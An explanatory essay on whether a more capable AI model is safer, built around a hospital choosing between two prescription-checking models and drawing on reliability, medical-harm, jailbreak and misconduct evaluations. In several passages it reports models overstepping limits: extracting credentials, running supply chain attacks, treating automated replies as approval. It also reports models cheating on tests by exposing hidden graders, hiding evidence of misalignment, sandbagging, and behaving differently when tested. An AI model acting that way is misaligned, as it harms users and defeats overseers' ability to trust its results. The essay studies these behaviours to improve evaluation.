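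ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* calls for complete tests with realistic data and as much of the real equipment as possible, and says that no software function should run in flight unless it is needed. Before moving A to the children's ward, the hospital could likewise test A on that ward's past prescriptions, using the ward's own records system. It should also remove any instructions written for the adult wards, such as a dose limit that doesn't account for a child's weight. A second copy of A wouldn't protect the children, because it would probably miss the same orders as the first.

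## Whether more capable models fail less often

The hospital would naturally start with B's higher benchmark scores when estimating how likely B is to be no worse than A. But someone who expects a more capable model to be safer may mean that it makes fewer errors on average, that it behaves more consistently, or that its remaining errors do less harm. One of these could be true of B even if the others are false. B might miss 3 dangerous prescriptions where A misses 6, yet catch an overdose on Monday and miss the same one on Tuesday. Its 3 misses might also be fatal, when A's 6 would have caused a day of nausea.

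### Accuracy and reliability in AI agents

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues measured accuracy and reliability separately. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model worked as an *agent*, using tools to carry out tasks in several steps. The tasks came from two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

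They scored each model on twelve measures in four groups:

| Group | What the measures capture |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts at a task have the same outcome, involve the same kinds of action, follow the same order, and use similar amounts of time and money |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool failures, changes in data format, and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the model's stated confidence matches its success rate (*calibration*), whether it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails (*discrimination*), and a score that combines the two |
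| Safety | How often the agent keeps to its rules, and how serious its violations are |

To measure consistency of outcome, they ran every task five times. If p is the share of runs that succeed, the task's score is (2p − 1)², and the model's score is the average over all tasks. Suppose the pharmacists run two models five times on each of ten dangerous prescriptions, and both models catch 80% overall. The steady model catches eight of the prescriptions every time and misses the other two every time, so p is either 1 or 0 for each prescription and the model's consistency is 1. The erratic model catches each of the ten in four runs out of five, so p is always 0.8 and the model's consistency is (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36.

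Either model could be the better choice for the hospital. If the erratic model's misses are independent, the hospital could run it three times on each order, raise an alert if any run does, and catch 99.2% of dangerous prescriptions, though with more false alarms. Running the steady model three times would gain nothing because it would miss the same orders each time, but the pharmacists could find out which orders those are and check them themselves.

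The formula can also lower a model's score when the model improves. If a model used to miss a drug interaction in all five runs and now catches it in three, its score for that case falls from 1 to 0.04, even though patients are safer.

Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability, the average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores, rose only slightly over 24 months of model releases and much less than accuracy. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer, but smaller models were often equally or more consistent. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways.

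Some differences that matter to a hospital don't show up in the averages. Most models coped well when a tool failed, but many still did worse when someone merely reworded the instructions. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than their predecessors. Discrimination matters because a model that claims 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the pharmacists choose which orders to re-read.

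Newer leading models also broke fewer rules. Violations by older and newer models alike were usually of low or moderate severity, so the study gives little reason to think the remaining violations are becoming milder. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of the overall score because an average can hide a rare disaster. Under their formula, an agent that behaves safely in 99% of tasks and causes the worst kind of harm in the other 1% would still score 0.99 for safety.

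Two benchmarks are a narrow basis for conclusions about agents in general, and neither involves medicine. The researchers used one harness for each benchmark, relied on an AI judge to rate violations, and didn't test deliberate attacks. They also corrected a mistake in an earlier preprint's calculation of outcome consistency, so figures quoted from that version may be wrong. The newest models they tested were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the results predate GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

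### Medical advice

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) looked for the same gap in medicine. They gave 31 models 100 cases based on real requests for advice from primary care doctors to specialists. A panel of 29 physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for how much good or harm each would do. A model made a harmful error if it recommended a harmful action or left out a necessary one.

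The worst model made at least one potentially severe error in 22.2% of cases, and the best did so in about 9%. Roughly three quarters of the severe errors were omissions. These are also the hospital's main worry, since a missed alert is an omission. Every model did better than a policy of only reassuring the patient, which led to a severe error in more than a quarter of cases. The best model also scored higher on safety than the ten doctors who tried a sample of the cases without AI.

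Safety was only moderately correlated with general ability. The correlation was 0.61 with scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 0.64 with rankings on LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers. Each benchmark therefore accounts for about 40% of the variation in safety. Scores on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, had no significant correlation with safety. A model's age, size and ability to reason step by step did not predict its safety either.

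These correlations allow a rough estimate of φ, the hospital's confidence that B is no worse than A. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve and someone picks two models at random from such a group. The model with the higher science score would also be safer about 71% of the time. If their science scores were two standard deviations apart, a very large gap for one group of models, this would rise to about 86%. The hospital would have to be about 94% sure before A's record reduced the testing that B needs, so benchmark scores alone don't justify that much confidence.

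But the correlation might be stronger across a wider range of models. Wu and colleagues chose models from roughly a single year, and comparing models of similar ability tends to weaken a correlation. B could be more capable than A by a larger margin than separates most of the models in their sample.

In 2026 Wu and colleagues revised the study, adding newer models such as GPT-5.5. Several specialist clinical tools, which look up medical sources before answering, now did better than the leading general models. For a narrow medical job, the right reference material may help more than another gain in general ability. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a later study of medical AI, reports potential for severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases in the revised test. The original figure was 22.2%, but the two editions tested different models and graded them differently, so the increase isn't evidence that performance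 got worse.

The choice of grader can greatly change such figures. *No-Harm-Jury* cites research in which AI judges barely agreed on absolute scores (0.042 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The AI judge in the revised NOHARM study had the easier task of matching each answer to a list that doctors had already rated. It agreed with doctors about as well as they agreed with one another (0.80 against 0.78).

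OpenAI has compared its newer models more directly on medical questions. On HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' uses of AI, GPT-5.5 scored 51.8, GPT-5.6 Sol 60.5 and GPT-6 Astra 64.7. But on HealthBench Consensus, which scores only behaviour that several physicians agreed was important, the three scored 95.6, 95.5 and 95.5. The newer models did much better on difficult clinical work but lost about as many points on the basics. Some of those lost points may be noise, since OpenAI believes that scores on the original HealthBench are close to the highest its grading allows.

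### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

Developers have better evidence that newer models make fewer errors in settings where the models can take actions as well as answer questions. OpenAI put several models into simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, then counted outcomes such as unauthorised payments, leaked data and deleted files. Sol caused such an outcome in 18.8% of tests and Astra in 3.4%. The rates fell to 8.0% and 3.0% with the instructions that users get by default, which tell the model when to ask for approval. In another test, where the models encountered a barrier such as an "access denied" message, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI also found that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors in conversations where users had complained about earlier models' mistakes.

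OpenAI trained Astra specifically to take care with consequential actions, and that may explain more of its improvement than greater capability does. In the family of models that includes Sol, Terra and Luna, Sol scored highest of the three on HealthBench Professional. Yet with the default instructions, it caused more bad outcomes (8.0%) than Luna (7.2%) or Terra (5.7%).

OpenAI then simulated how Astra would behave in OpenAI staff's coding work. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that over 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct and Sol received 73. But Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials. In one of Astra's serious cases, it extracted a credential and used it to read Slack messages.

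The fall from 73 to 34 may overstate the improvement. OpenAI identified misconduct by examining the reasoning that a model writes as it works, and it reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. OpenAI may therefore have missed more of Astra's misconduct than Sol's.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ranked the two models in the opposite order in a September comparison, described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The comparison measured how often a model went beyond the limits of a security test and completed a *supply chain attack*, which means tampering with software that other people would install. Astra did this in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

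AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra with the filters that normally block hacking switched off. The test was simulated, and Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of this. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that AISI first gave Astra a summary of earlier failed attempts, which may have encouraged it to try something more drastic. When AISI rewrote the instructions to state exactly which systems were in scope, Astra still completed such attacks, but only occasionally. The 29.2% rate therefore applies to one set of test conditions and can't serve as an estimate for ordinary use.

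Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A user who answered such requests promptly might have stopped some of the attacks. A hospital that left a model running overnight, with nobody to answer, would be closer to AISI's setup.

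AISI thinks Astra could attempt similar attacks outside a simulation, and OpenAI has since held back the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over similar concerns. AISI's *Incident Report* discloses that another developer's AI agents have already taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, during a routine test with open internet access. In October, AISI published an investigation of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 pursued a supply chain attack in that incident.

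Misconduct doesn't rise steadily with ability, however. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that in another set of AISI hacking tests, GPT-5.4 broke the rules in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. With about 475 runs for each model, chance could easily produce differences of that size. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 broke the rules in 9.1% of runs and its Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

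### How a better model can cause worse failures

OpenAI's and AISI's results can both be right because they measured different things. Most of OpenAI's tests counted how often a model overstepped in office work, while AISI's headline figure counted completed attacks, which require skill as well as a tendency to break the rules. Suppose one model tries to exceed its limits in 20% of runs and succeeds in 30% of those attempts, so it completes an attack in 6% of runs. A second model that tries half as often but always succeeds completes one in 10% of runs, so it does more damage even though it tries to break the rules less often.

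There is separate evidence that Astra has more of the necessary skill. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took over a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. But skill can't fully explain the 29.2%, because AISI also found that Astra carried out unauthorised attack activity more often than the older models.

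Better models also tend to get more authority. Suppose B misses 5 dangerous prescriptions a year where A misses 10. If one miss in five injures a patient, B's misses injure one patient a year and A's injure two. The hospital therefore lets B edit the standard orders that doctors choose from a menu, which it never allowed A to do. Once in five years, B puts a wrong dose into a standard order, and 40 patients receive it before anyone notices. If one in five of them is injured, that adds 8 injuries every five years, or 1.6 a year. B's total is then 2.6 injuries a year, compared with A's 2.

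B would still look better on any test that counts errors. The hospital handles about 500,000 prescriptions a year, so the disastrous edit adds one error in 2.5 million prescriptions, or about five years' worth. A might have made the same mistake if it could edit orders, so the harm comes partly from the hospital's decision to let B edit them. Rabanser and colleagues recommend requiring more reliability from a model the more it does without human review. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably can be a useful assistant, but they would not accept it working alone.

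People may also check a better model less carefully. Wu and colleagues warn that more capable systems can "paradoxically heighten risk" because doctors come to trust them and stop noticing their errors. Suppose the pharmacists caught half of A's 10 misses a year, and the other 5 reached patients. If B's good record leads them to stop re-reading the orders it has passed, all 5 of its misses will reach patients, the same number as with A.

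### What the hospital could measure

If the hospital has kept A's 3,000 cases and B catches all of them, including the six A missed, that would be good evidence that B makes fewer errors. If the two models were equally accurate, each of the six disagreements would be like a coin toss, and all six would favor the same model only about 3% of the time.

A smaller advantage takes far more testing to detect. If A misses 0.2% of dangerous prescriptions and B misses 0.1%, the pharmacists would need about 23,500 cases for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is nearly five years' worth of the hospital's dangerous prescriptions. They could detect a difference more quickly by testing the kinds of prescription that A misses more often. A misses about 2% of dangerous prescriptions for children, and if B misses half as many, about 2,300 of these prescriptions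 would be enough.

To test consistency, the pharmacists could run each of a few hundred difficult orders five times, rewording the notes in some of the runs. They should look at the results for individual orders as well as the overall score, to find the orders that B catches only some of the time.

Without knowing which model made each miss, the pharmacists should rate how badly it could hurt the patient. They can then compare the serious misses separately. If A's six misses were all minor and B had two that could have killed someone, the hospital should prefer A on that evidence, even though B made fewer errors.

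The pharmacists need to test B's conduct in the simulator, with the same permissions it will have on the wards. They should include jobs that B can't finish without breaking a rule, because OpenAI and AISI saw models overstep after meeting a barrier or hearing about earlier failures. They should count failed attempts to break a rule as well as successful ones, since B may succeed after the next update.

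To rule out a disastrous edit that happens once in 2.5 million prescriptions, the hospital would need about 7.5 million runs without one, or 15 years of its prescriptions. But it can prevent this failure by not letting B edit the standard orders.

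## Whether tests predict failures in deployment

Every upper bound on A's or B's miss rate holds only if the test cases resemble the prescriptions the hospital will handle. If the tests leave out some kinds of prescription, a model can pass thousands of tests and still fail on the wards.

### Why more of the same tests may not help

Suppose the pharmacists test B on single typed orders, and nobody disputes its alerts. On the wards, doctors dispute the alert on one in 20 dangerous prescriptions. If B withdraws an alert whenever a doctor objects, this defect will make it miss 5% of dangerous prescriptions on the wards but none in the tests.

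Let b be the probability, before testing, that B has a defect the tests can't trigger, and let f be the share of dangerous prescriptions it would miss as a result. A model with the defect is as likely to pass the tests as one without it, so clean results leave b where it was. The expected miss rate therefore has a floor:

expected miss rate ≥ b × f

If b is 2% and f is 5%, the floor is 0.1%. By the rule of three, 3,000 clean cases would put the upper bound on B's miss rate at 0.1%, and 30,000 would put it at 0.01%. But the expected miss rate would still be at least 0.1% after 30,000 cases, because the rule of three doesn't account for the blind spot.

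More tests do help with a defect they can trigger. If B missed 5% of typed orders, its chance of handling 100 of them without a miss would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Pharmacists who had put the chance of such a defect at 2% could lower their estimate to about 1 in 8,000 after 100 typed orders with no misses.

Clean results can even slightly raise the probability of a defect that the tests can't trigger. Suppose the pharmacists think there is a 10% chance that B has a defect their tests can trigger, a 2% chance that it has one they can't trigger, and an 88% chance that it has neither. A hundred clean cases nearly eliminate the first possibility, so the probabilities of the other two rise proportionally, and the 2% becomes about 2.2%.

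To lower b, the pharmacists need a different kind of test. Suppose they spend an afternoon disputing B's alerts, which would expose the defect 80% of the time if B had it. If B passes, b falls from 2% to 0.4% and the floor falls from 0.1% to 0.02%. The pharmacists learn more about this defect from that afternoon than from any number of typed orders. But both the 2% and the 80% are guesses, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure the chance of a defect that nobody has thought of.

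### What public benchmarks leave out

The general benchmarks on which B scores highly may have large gaps. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared public benchmarks with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code lists 13 capabilities and 9 *propensities*, or behavioural tendencies, that matter for severe risks. The researchers classified the 194,955 questions in six benchmarks by which of these 22 items each one tested.

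Experts labelled 597 of the questions by hand, and the researchers then checked how well three AI models reproduced the labels. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best. It scored 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, so they used it to label the full set. A question could count under more than one item. These are some of the totals:

| What the questions test | Number of questions |
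|---|---|
| Stating falsehoods as fact (*hallucination*) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Hacking | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | 17 |
| Seeking power or resisting changes to its goals | 15 |
| Acting autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying, improving or modifying itself | 0 |
| Carrying out AI research | 0 |
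| Colluding or clashing with other AI systems | 0 |

Even the large totals overstate the coverage. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. They are included because a wrong answer to a factual question is a false statement, but they don't distinguish a model that lacks knowledge from one that makes things up. Another 813 questions count as tests of whether a model shares human values, but most of them ask about ethical theories. Although 36,258 questions concern reliability, none of the six benchmarks systematically checks whether a model gives the same answer when asked again later or after a small change in the input, which the hospital would want to know.

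The zeros are less surprising than they look, because people don't expect an exam to reveal whether a model evades oversight. Prandi and colleagues also left out coding benchmarks and the specialist tests that developers run, including SecureBio's, which their survey found at both OpenAI and Anthropic. The study therefore supports its claim that public benchmarks are insufficient on their own, but it doesn't show that nobody tests for these risks.

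Two later papers examine how well safety tests measure what they do cover. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 79% of the safety benchmarks it reviewed score safety only as a pass rate, ignoring how severe each failure is. On such a test, missing a tenfold overdose of morphine counts the same as missing a double dose of vitamin C. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) sets out a rubric for judging whether a test measures what it is meant to. For example, a test of strategic deception should distinguish it from flattery and rule out that the model is repeating something it memorised.

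### Single questions and whole conversations

Anthropic's advice on this problem, *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026), draws on the company's own experience. It points out that when Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on tests somebody built. The paper defines a safety evaluation as a measure of how likely a model is to cause or contribute to harm, and how severe the harm would be. One example, close to the hospital's work, is a user who asks for the right dose of a drug. The user means no harm, but a wrong answer could cause some.

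Many safety tests send a model one harmful request and record whether it refuses. A model that refused every question about suicide would do well on such a test, but Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic counts declining to engage with someone in crisis as a failure in itself. The company therefore recommends measuring unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers. The hospital likewise has to count both false alarms and misses.

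Business Standard describes the paper's example of what a single-prompt test would miss, in which a user presents a romance scam as an effort to find a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question may look harmless, but together they suggest a plan to target vulnerable people. Anthropic has one AI model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model writes. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate. If each reply had an independent 3% chance of being inappropriate, the failure rate would be 3% in a single-question test but 26% in a test with ten-reply conversations.

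Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that the networking company Cisco tried to talk 15 models out of their safeguards, using about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 attacks that developed over several messages. Cisco says that single prompts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 2.74% of the time and the longer attacks 24.68% of the time, about nine times as often. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, by contrast, had a relatively high failure rate on single prompts but the lowest of all 15 models, about 8%, in the longer attacks. A buyer who compared only the single-prompt scores could have picked a model that was more vulnerable to longer attacks.

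Turning on step-by-step reasoning in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast made almost as much difference, cutting the success rate of the longer attacks from 88.30% to 43.47%. None of these rates applies to the hospital's wards, because its nurses aren't trying to defeat a safeguard. But the change in ranking is a reason to test A and B in conversations before choosing between them.

Simulated conversations have a weakness too, because the results depend on which model plays the user. *FIGS* (2026), a test of whether models tell users what they want to hear, reran 100 scenarios of one type with a stronger model as the user. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's failure rate rose from 17% to 42%, Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 40% to 63%, and GLM 5.3's from 10% to 31%. The three models stayed in the same order, so a simulated user may be good enough for choosing between A and B, even if the hospital can't use it to predict how often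 either will give way to a real doctor.

Using an AI model to grade answers adds another source of error. The grader may pass an answer that contains dangerous information because it also includes a warning. Anthropic recommends checking these graders against human experts and reporting statistical uncertainty. It also cautions that small design choices, such as the order of options in a multiple-choice question, can change a score.

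### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, can hide failures even when a test covers the right situations. Suppose B fails 5% of the time when it does not recognise a situation as a test, but it recognises 80% of tests and never fails those. Its failure rate in testing is then 1%, and it has a 37% chance of passing all 100 tests in a set of 100, compared with 0.6% if it recognised none of them. If it recognised every test, testing could never reveal the problem.

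In 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a scenario in which it could blackmail a fictional employee, and instructed it to consider whether the situation was real. According to *I'm Afraid I Can't Let You Do That*, a paper from the AI data company Scale, the model's responses described the scenario as a likely test 65% of the time. Scale built its own version around a set of invented emails, and Opus 4 recognised the test without any prompting. Changing the names didn't prevent this. The model's written reasoning stopped mentioning a test only after Scale added routine messages, such as IT tickets, and made the incriminating ones subtler.

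A model may recognise a test without saying so. Late in 2025, outside testers gave two of Anthropic's models tasks that offered a chance to sabotage safety research. A preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test about half as often as the earlier Sonnet 4.5 did (12.7% of cases versus 26.5% without step-by-step reasoning, and 17.1% versus 36.3% with it). But when the testers asked the models directly to distinguish tests from real use, Opus 4.5 was at least as accurate as Sonnet 4.5, and 2–3% more accurate in some settings.

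Some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic's 2026 risk report found this in some scenarios. Anthropic also thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers can detect. A model could *sandbag*, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, perhaps to improve its chances of release or to reduce monitoring. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, quoted by NPR, warned that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe nobody is watching.

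Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* describes telling Claude Opus 4 that the date was May 2028 and implying that the model was a misaligned superintelligence. The model readily played the part. A test built around a dramatic story may therefore measure how well a model follows the story. Scale's results differed notably from Anthropic's, and one difference between the tests was that Anthropic's prompt stated outright that every alternative to blackmail was impossible or had already failed.

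The hospital has some reason to trust B's test results less than A's. If the pharmacists tested A on live orders, A had nothing artificial to notice, while B's test cases may have included invented patients and suspiciously tidy notes. A more capable model may also be better at noticing such clues, although one pair of Anthropic models is too little evidence to say by how much. How much less to trust B's results should depend on what was tested. B has no obvious reason to catch an overdose in a test and ignore the same overdose on a ward. But a model might respect the limits of its permissions only when it suspects that someone is checking, so clean results on tests of those limits deserve more doubt.

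### Older tests and training data

A's record can also mislead the hospital if part of it comes from public tests. Questions that have been online for years may end up in a model's training data, so the model may have memorised the answers. Prandi and colleagues note that GPT-4's training included data from two mathematics benchmarks, and cite research that found signs of memorised test questions in many leading models. If A had seen a fifth of a test's questions and got all of those right, a 5% failure rate on new questions would appear as 4% on the test.

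Giving both models the same old benchmark could favor B, even though it seems fair. A can have memorized only questions that were public before its training ended, while B's training ended later and may include everything published in between.

The pharmacists' own 3,000 cases are safer than a public test, as long as no developer has trained on them. To check a public test for leakage, the pharmacists could write 100 new questions of similar difficulty and see whether a model does noticeably worse on those.

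### Three answers from one set of tests

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, and got three very different results from one set of tests. The set had more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*). Sol cheated on them more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up.

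METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one case Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depended on how METR scored such runs:

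| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the results | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, though the model and its answers were the same. Excluding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several long tasks, which are the most informative about a strong model. The 95% intervals understate the uncertainty because each is calculated under only one scoring rule.

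METR doesn't treat any of the three as a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was probably not far beyond other leading models, but it based this on benchmark results OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says that the review didn't change its conclusions, but that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

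The hospital's stored prescriptions could allow a similar shortcut. Suppose the pharmacists copied the patient's notes after the injury in 30 of B's 100 cases, and those notes mention the antidote. B could raise an alert because of the antidote, without recognising that the dose was too high. If the pharmacists leave those 30 cases out, 70 remain and the upper bound on B's miss rate rises from 2.95% to 4.2%. If the 30 also include most of the difficult orders, the pharmacists will know little about how B handles them. They should instead delete everything written after the original order and run the cases again.

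### How often an assessment would catch a defect

Evaluators accept much of this criticism but still think their results are useful. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a nonprofit research group, told NPR that evaluations are among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, said it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the settings tested. But he thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat in pursuit of goals beyond their immediate task.

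How much a clean assessment should reassure anyone depends on how often the assessment would catch a real defect, which was 80% of the time in the hospital's example. Anthropic concluded that its Claude Mythos Preview probably had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk of misaligned behaviour. It relied on a claim that its assessment would have caught such tendencies, and it was only "moderately confident" in that claim.

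Redwood Research argues that the available evidence doesn't strongly support such claims. Some of that evidence comes from *auditing games*, in which one team gives a model a hidden defect and another team tries to find it. If auditors found 8 of 10 planted defects, the catch rate for real defects could be lower than 80%, because the defects that researchers think of planting may be easier to find than the ones that arise by accident in training. The hospital could play a small version of the game by altering ten of B's answers and seeing how many its graders notice. That would test the graders, but it wouldn't show whether the cases cover what matters.

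### Tests drawn from real use

Building tests from real work can reduce the differences between tests and deployment. Anthropic asks that a test scenario credibly represent how the behaviour appears in use, and that the means of access and the environment match the risk in question. Its risk report describes scenarios that start from real internal transcripts and run on realistic systems. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes a similar approach, in which testers simulate how a model would behave while helping with safety research inside an AI company.

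Scale's experience suggests that realistic details make a model less likely to say that it is being tested. But this is evidence about what the model writes. It doesn't show whether a model that fails the realistic test will also fail on the wards, which is what the hospital wants to know. Anthropic treats realism as only a partial remedy and also uses other arguments.

The hospital can collect better evidence because it sees what happens to its patients. A's record is compatible with up to about 20 misses a year, so if the pharmacists usually find half of them, they should expect to find no more than about 10. If they found 20 in a year, the more likely explanation would be that A was failing in ways the 3,000 cases didn't cover or that the mix of prescriptions had changed, rather than chance. A few years of such checks would show how far to trust the tests, though only for A and the kinds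 of failure the pharmacists can detect.

### Looking at the model's internal activity

Researchers can also look for signs inside the model that it has recognised a test. A neural network represents information as patterns of numbers, and researchers can sometimes identify a pattern that corresponds to a concept. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes attempts to find patterns that represent being in a test, suppress them, and see how the model's behaviour changed. If misconduct rises when researchers suppress such a pattern, the model's good behaviour probably depended in part on recognising the test.

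This method addresses the problem directly, because it doesn't rely on the model's output to reveal whether it has recognised a test. But researchers may suppress only part of the pattern, or disrupt something else at the same time. The comparison also takes place within a test, so it can show that recognising tests affects behaviour, but not how often the model will fail in use. The hospital would also need access to B's internal workings, which vendors rarely give to customers.

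A model's written reasoning is easier to inspect. METR had access to Sol's and welcomed OpenAI's decision not to train the model on what that reasoning contained, since such training might teach a model to hide its intentions. Sol's open misbehavior also reassured METR, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. METR would be more worried if later models showed much less misconduct, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It added that a traditional evaluation before release can't determine whether they have, because outsiders would need deep access to a developer's internal systems.

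### Monitoring after release

Monitoring can find failures that nobody thought to test for. According to METR, OpenAI's monitoring of its staff's use of Sol revealed relevant incidents, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. Anthropic's *Alignment* lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions that the company saw in evaluations and in its own use of Claude. For Claude Code, its programming tool, Anthropic combines tests with monitoring of real use, user research, and trials that give different users different versions.

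Monitoring is the most direct of these methods because it records real failures. But it finds each kind of failure only after it has happened, and incident reports don't show how many failures went unnoticed.

Suppose the hospital starts using B, and B does withdraw its alert whenever a doctor objects. It would miss 250 dangerous prescriptions a year. If monitoring finds one miss in ten, the pharmacists would discover the problem after about ten misses, or about two weeks. At one injury for every five misses, two patients would have been hurt by then. A blind spot that affected only one dangerous prescription in 1,000 would cause five misses a year, so the pharmacists would need about two years to find it, and two patients would again have been hurt by then.

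## Using the capable model inside tested limits

In both examples, patients were hurt because B acted alone until somebody noticed the fault. Engineers who design flight controls and self-driving cars often guard against this by pairing a more capable component, which does the work, with a simpler, verified one that monitors it and takes over when it reaches certain limits. The hospital could use B this way instead of choosing one model over the other, provided it can say what the limits are.

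### The Simplex design

Sha (2001) called the principle "using simplicity to control complexity", and illustrates it with sorting in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program always works but can't prove the same for a fast, complicated one. They can still run the fast program inside a wrapper that lets it rearrange the items in a list but never add, change or delete any. When it finishes, a simple check goes through the list once to confirm that it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is always correct however bad the fast program is.

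This works because checking that a list is sorted is much easier than sorting it. Flight control has no equivalent check, since it may be impossible to tell whether a given command is the right one. Sha's *Simplex* architecture therefore checks only whether the aircraft would remain safely stable after the command. The system rejects any command that might fail this test and otherwise accepts the complex controller's choice.

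The Boeing 777 has a pair of controllers much like A and B. Its normal controller is complex software written for that aircraft. Its backup uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the backup can stabilise, so the older control laws protect passengers even while the newer software is flying. Crenshaw (2008) describes the result as a system with the safety of the backup algorithm and the features of the normal one.

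### What must be true

Aviation engineers call this approach *run-time assurance*. The standards body ASTM International published its first standard on it, F3269, in 2017, and the current edition is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who were in the working group that revised the standard, explain the architecture in *ASTM F3269*. A *safety monitor* watches the untrusted component, or the aircraft as a whole. When the monitor detects misbehaviour, a switch hands control to a *recovery function* that keeps the aircraft safe. Engineers set the monitor's threshold short of the real danger so that it acts early enough for the recovery to succeed.

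The untrusted component may operate only in situations where a monitor can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, engineers must build it or forbid operation in those situations. The monitor, switch and recovery function need the level of assurance that the job demands. Sha adds that faults in the complex component must not be able to corrupt the simple one.

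A cargo drone studied by the German Aerospace Center meets these conditions. Its limit is a boundary on a map, and if it crosses that boundary, the system ends the flight before the drone can reach a populated area. The system can measure the drone's position continuously, and nobody has to judge whether the autopilot's plan was good.

The pharmacists could apply the same rule to each kind of order, with holding the order for a pharmacist as the fallback:

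| Danger | What a simple program could check | Could B clear the order alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Overdose of one drug | The dose against a fixed maximum for the patient's weight | Yes |
| Allergy entered in the allergy field | The drug against that field | Yes |
| Allergy mentioned only in the notes | Nothing reliable | No |
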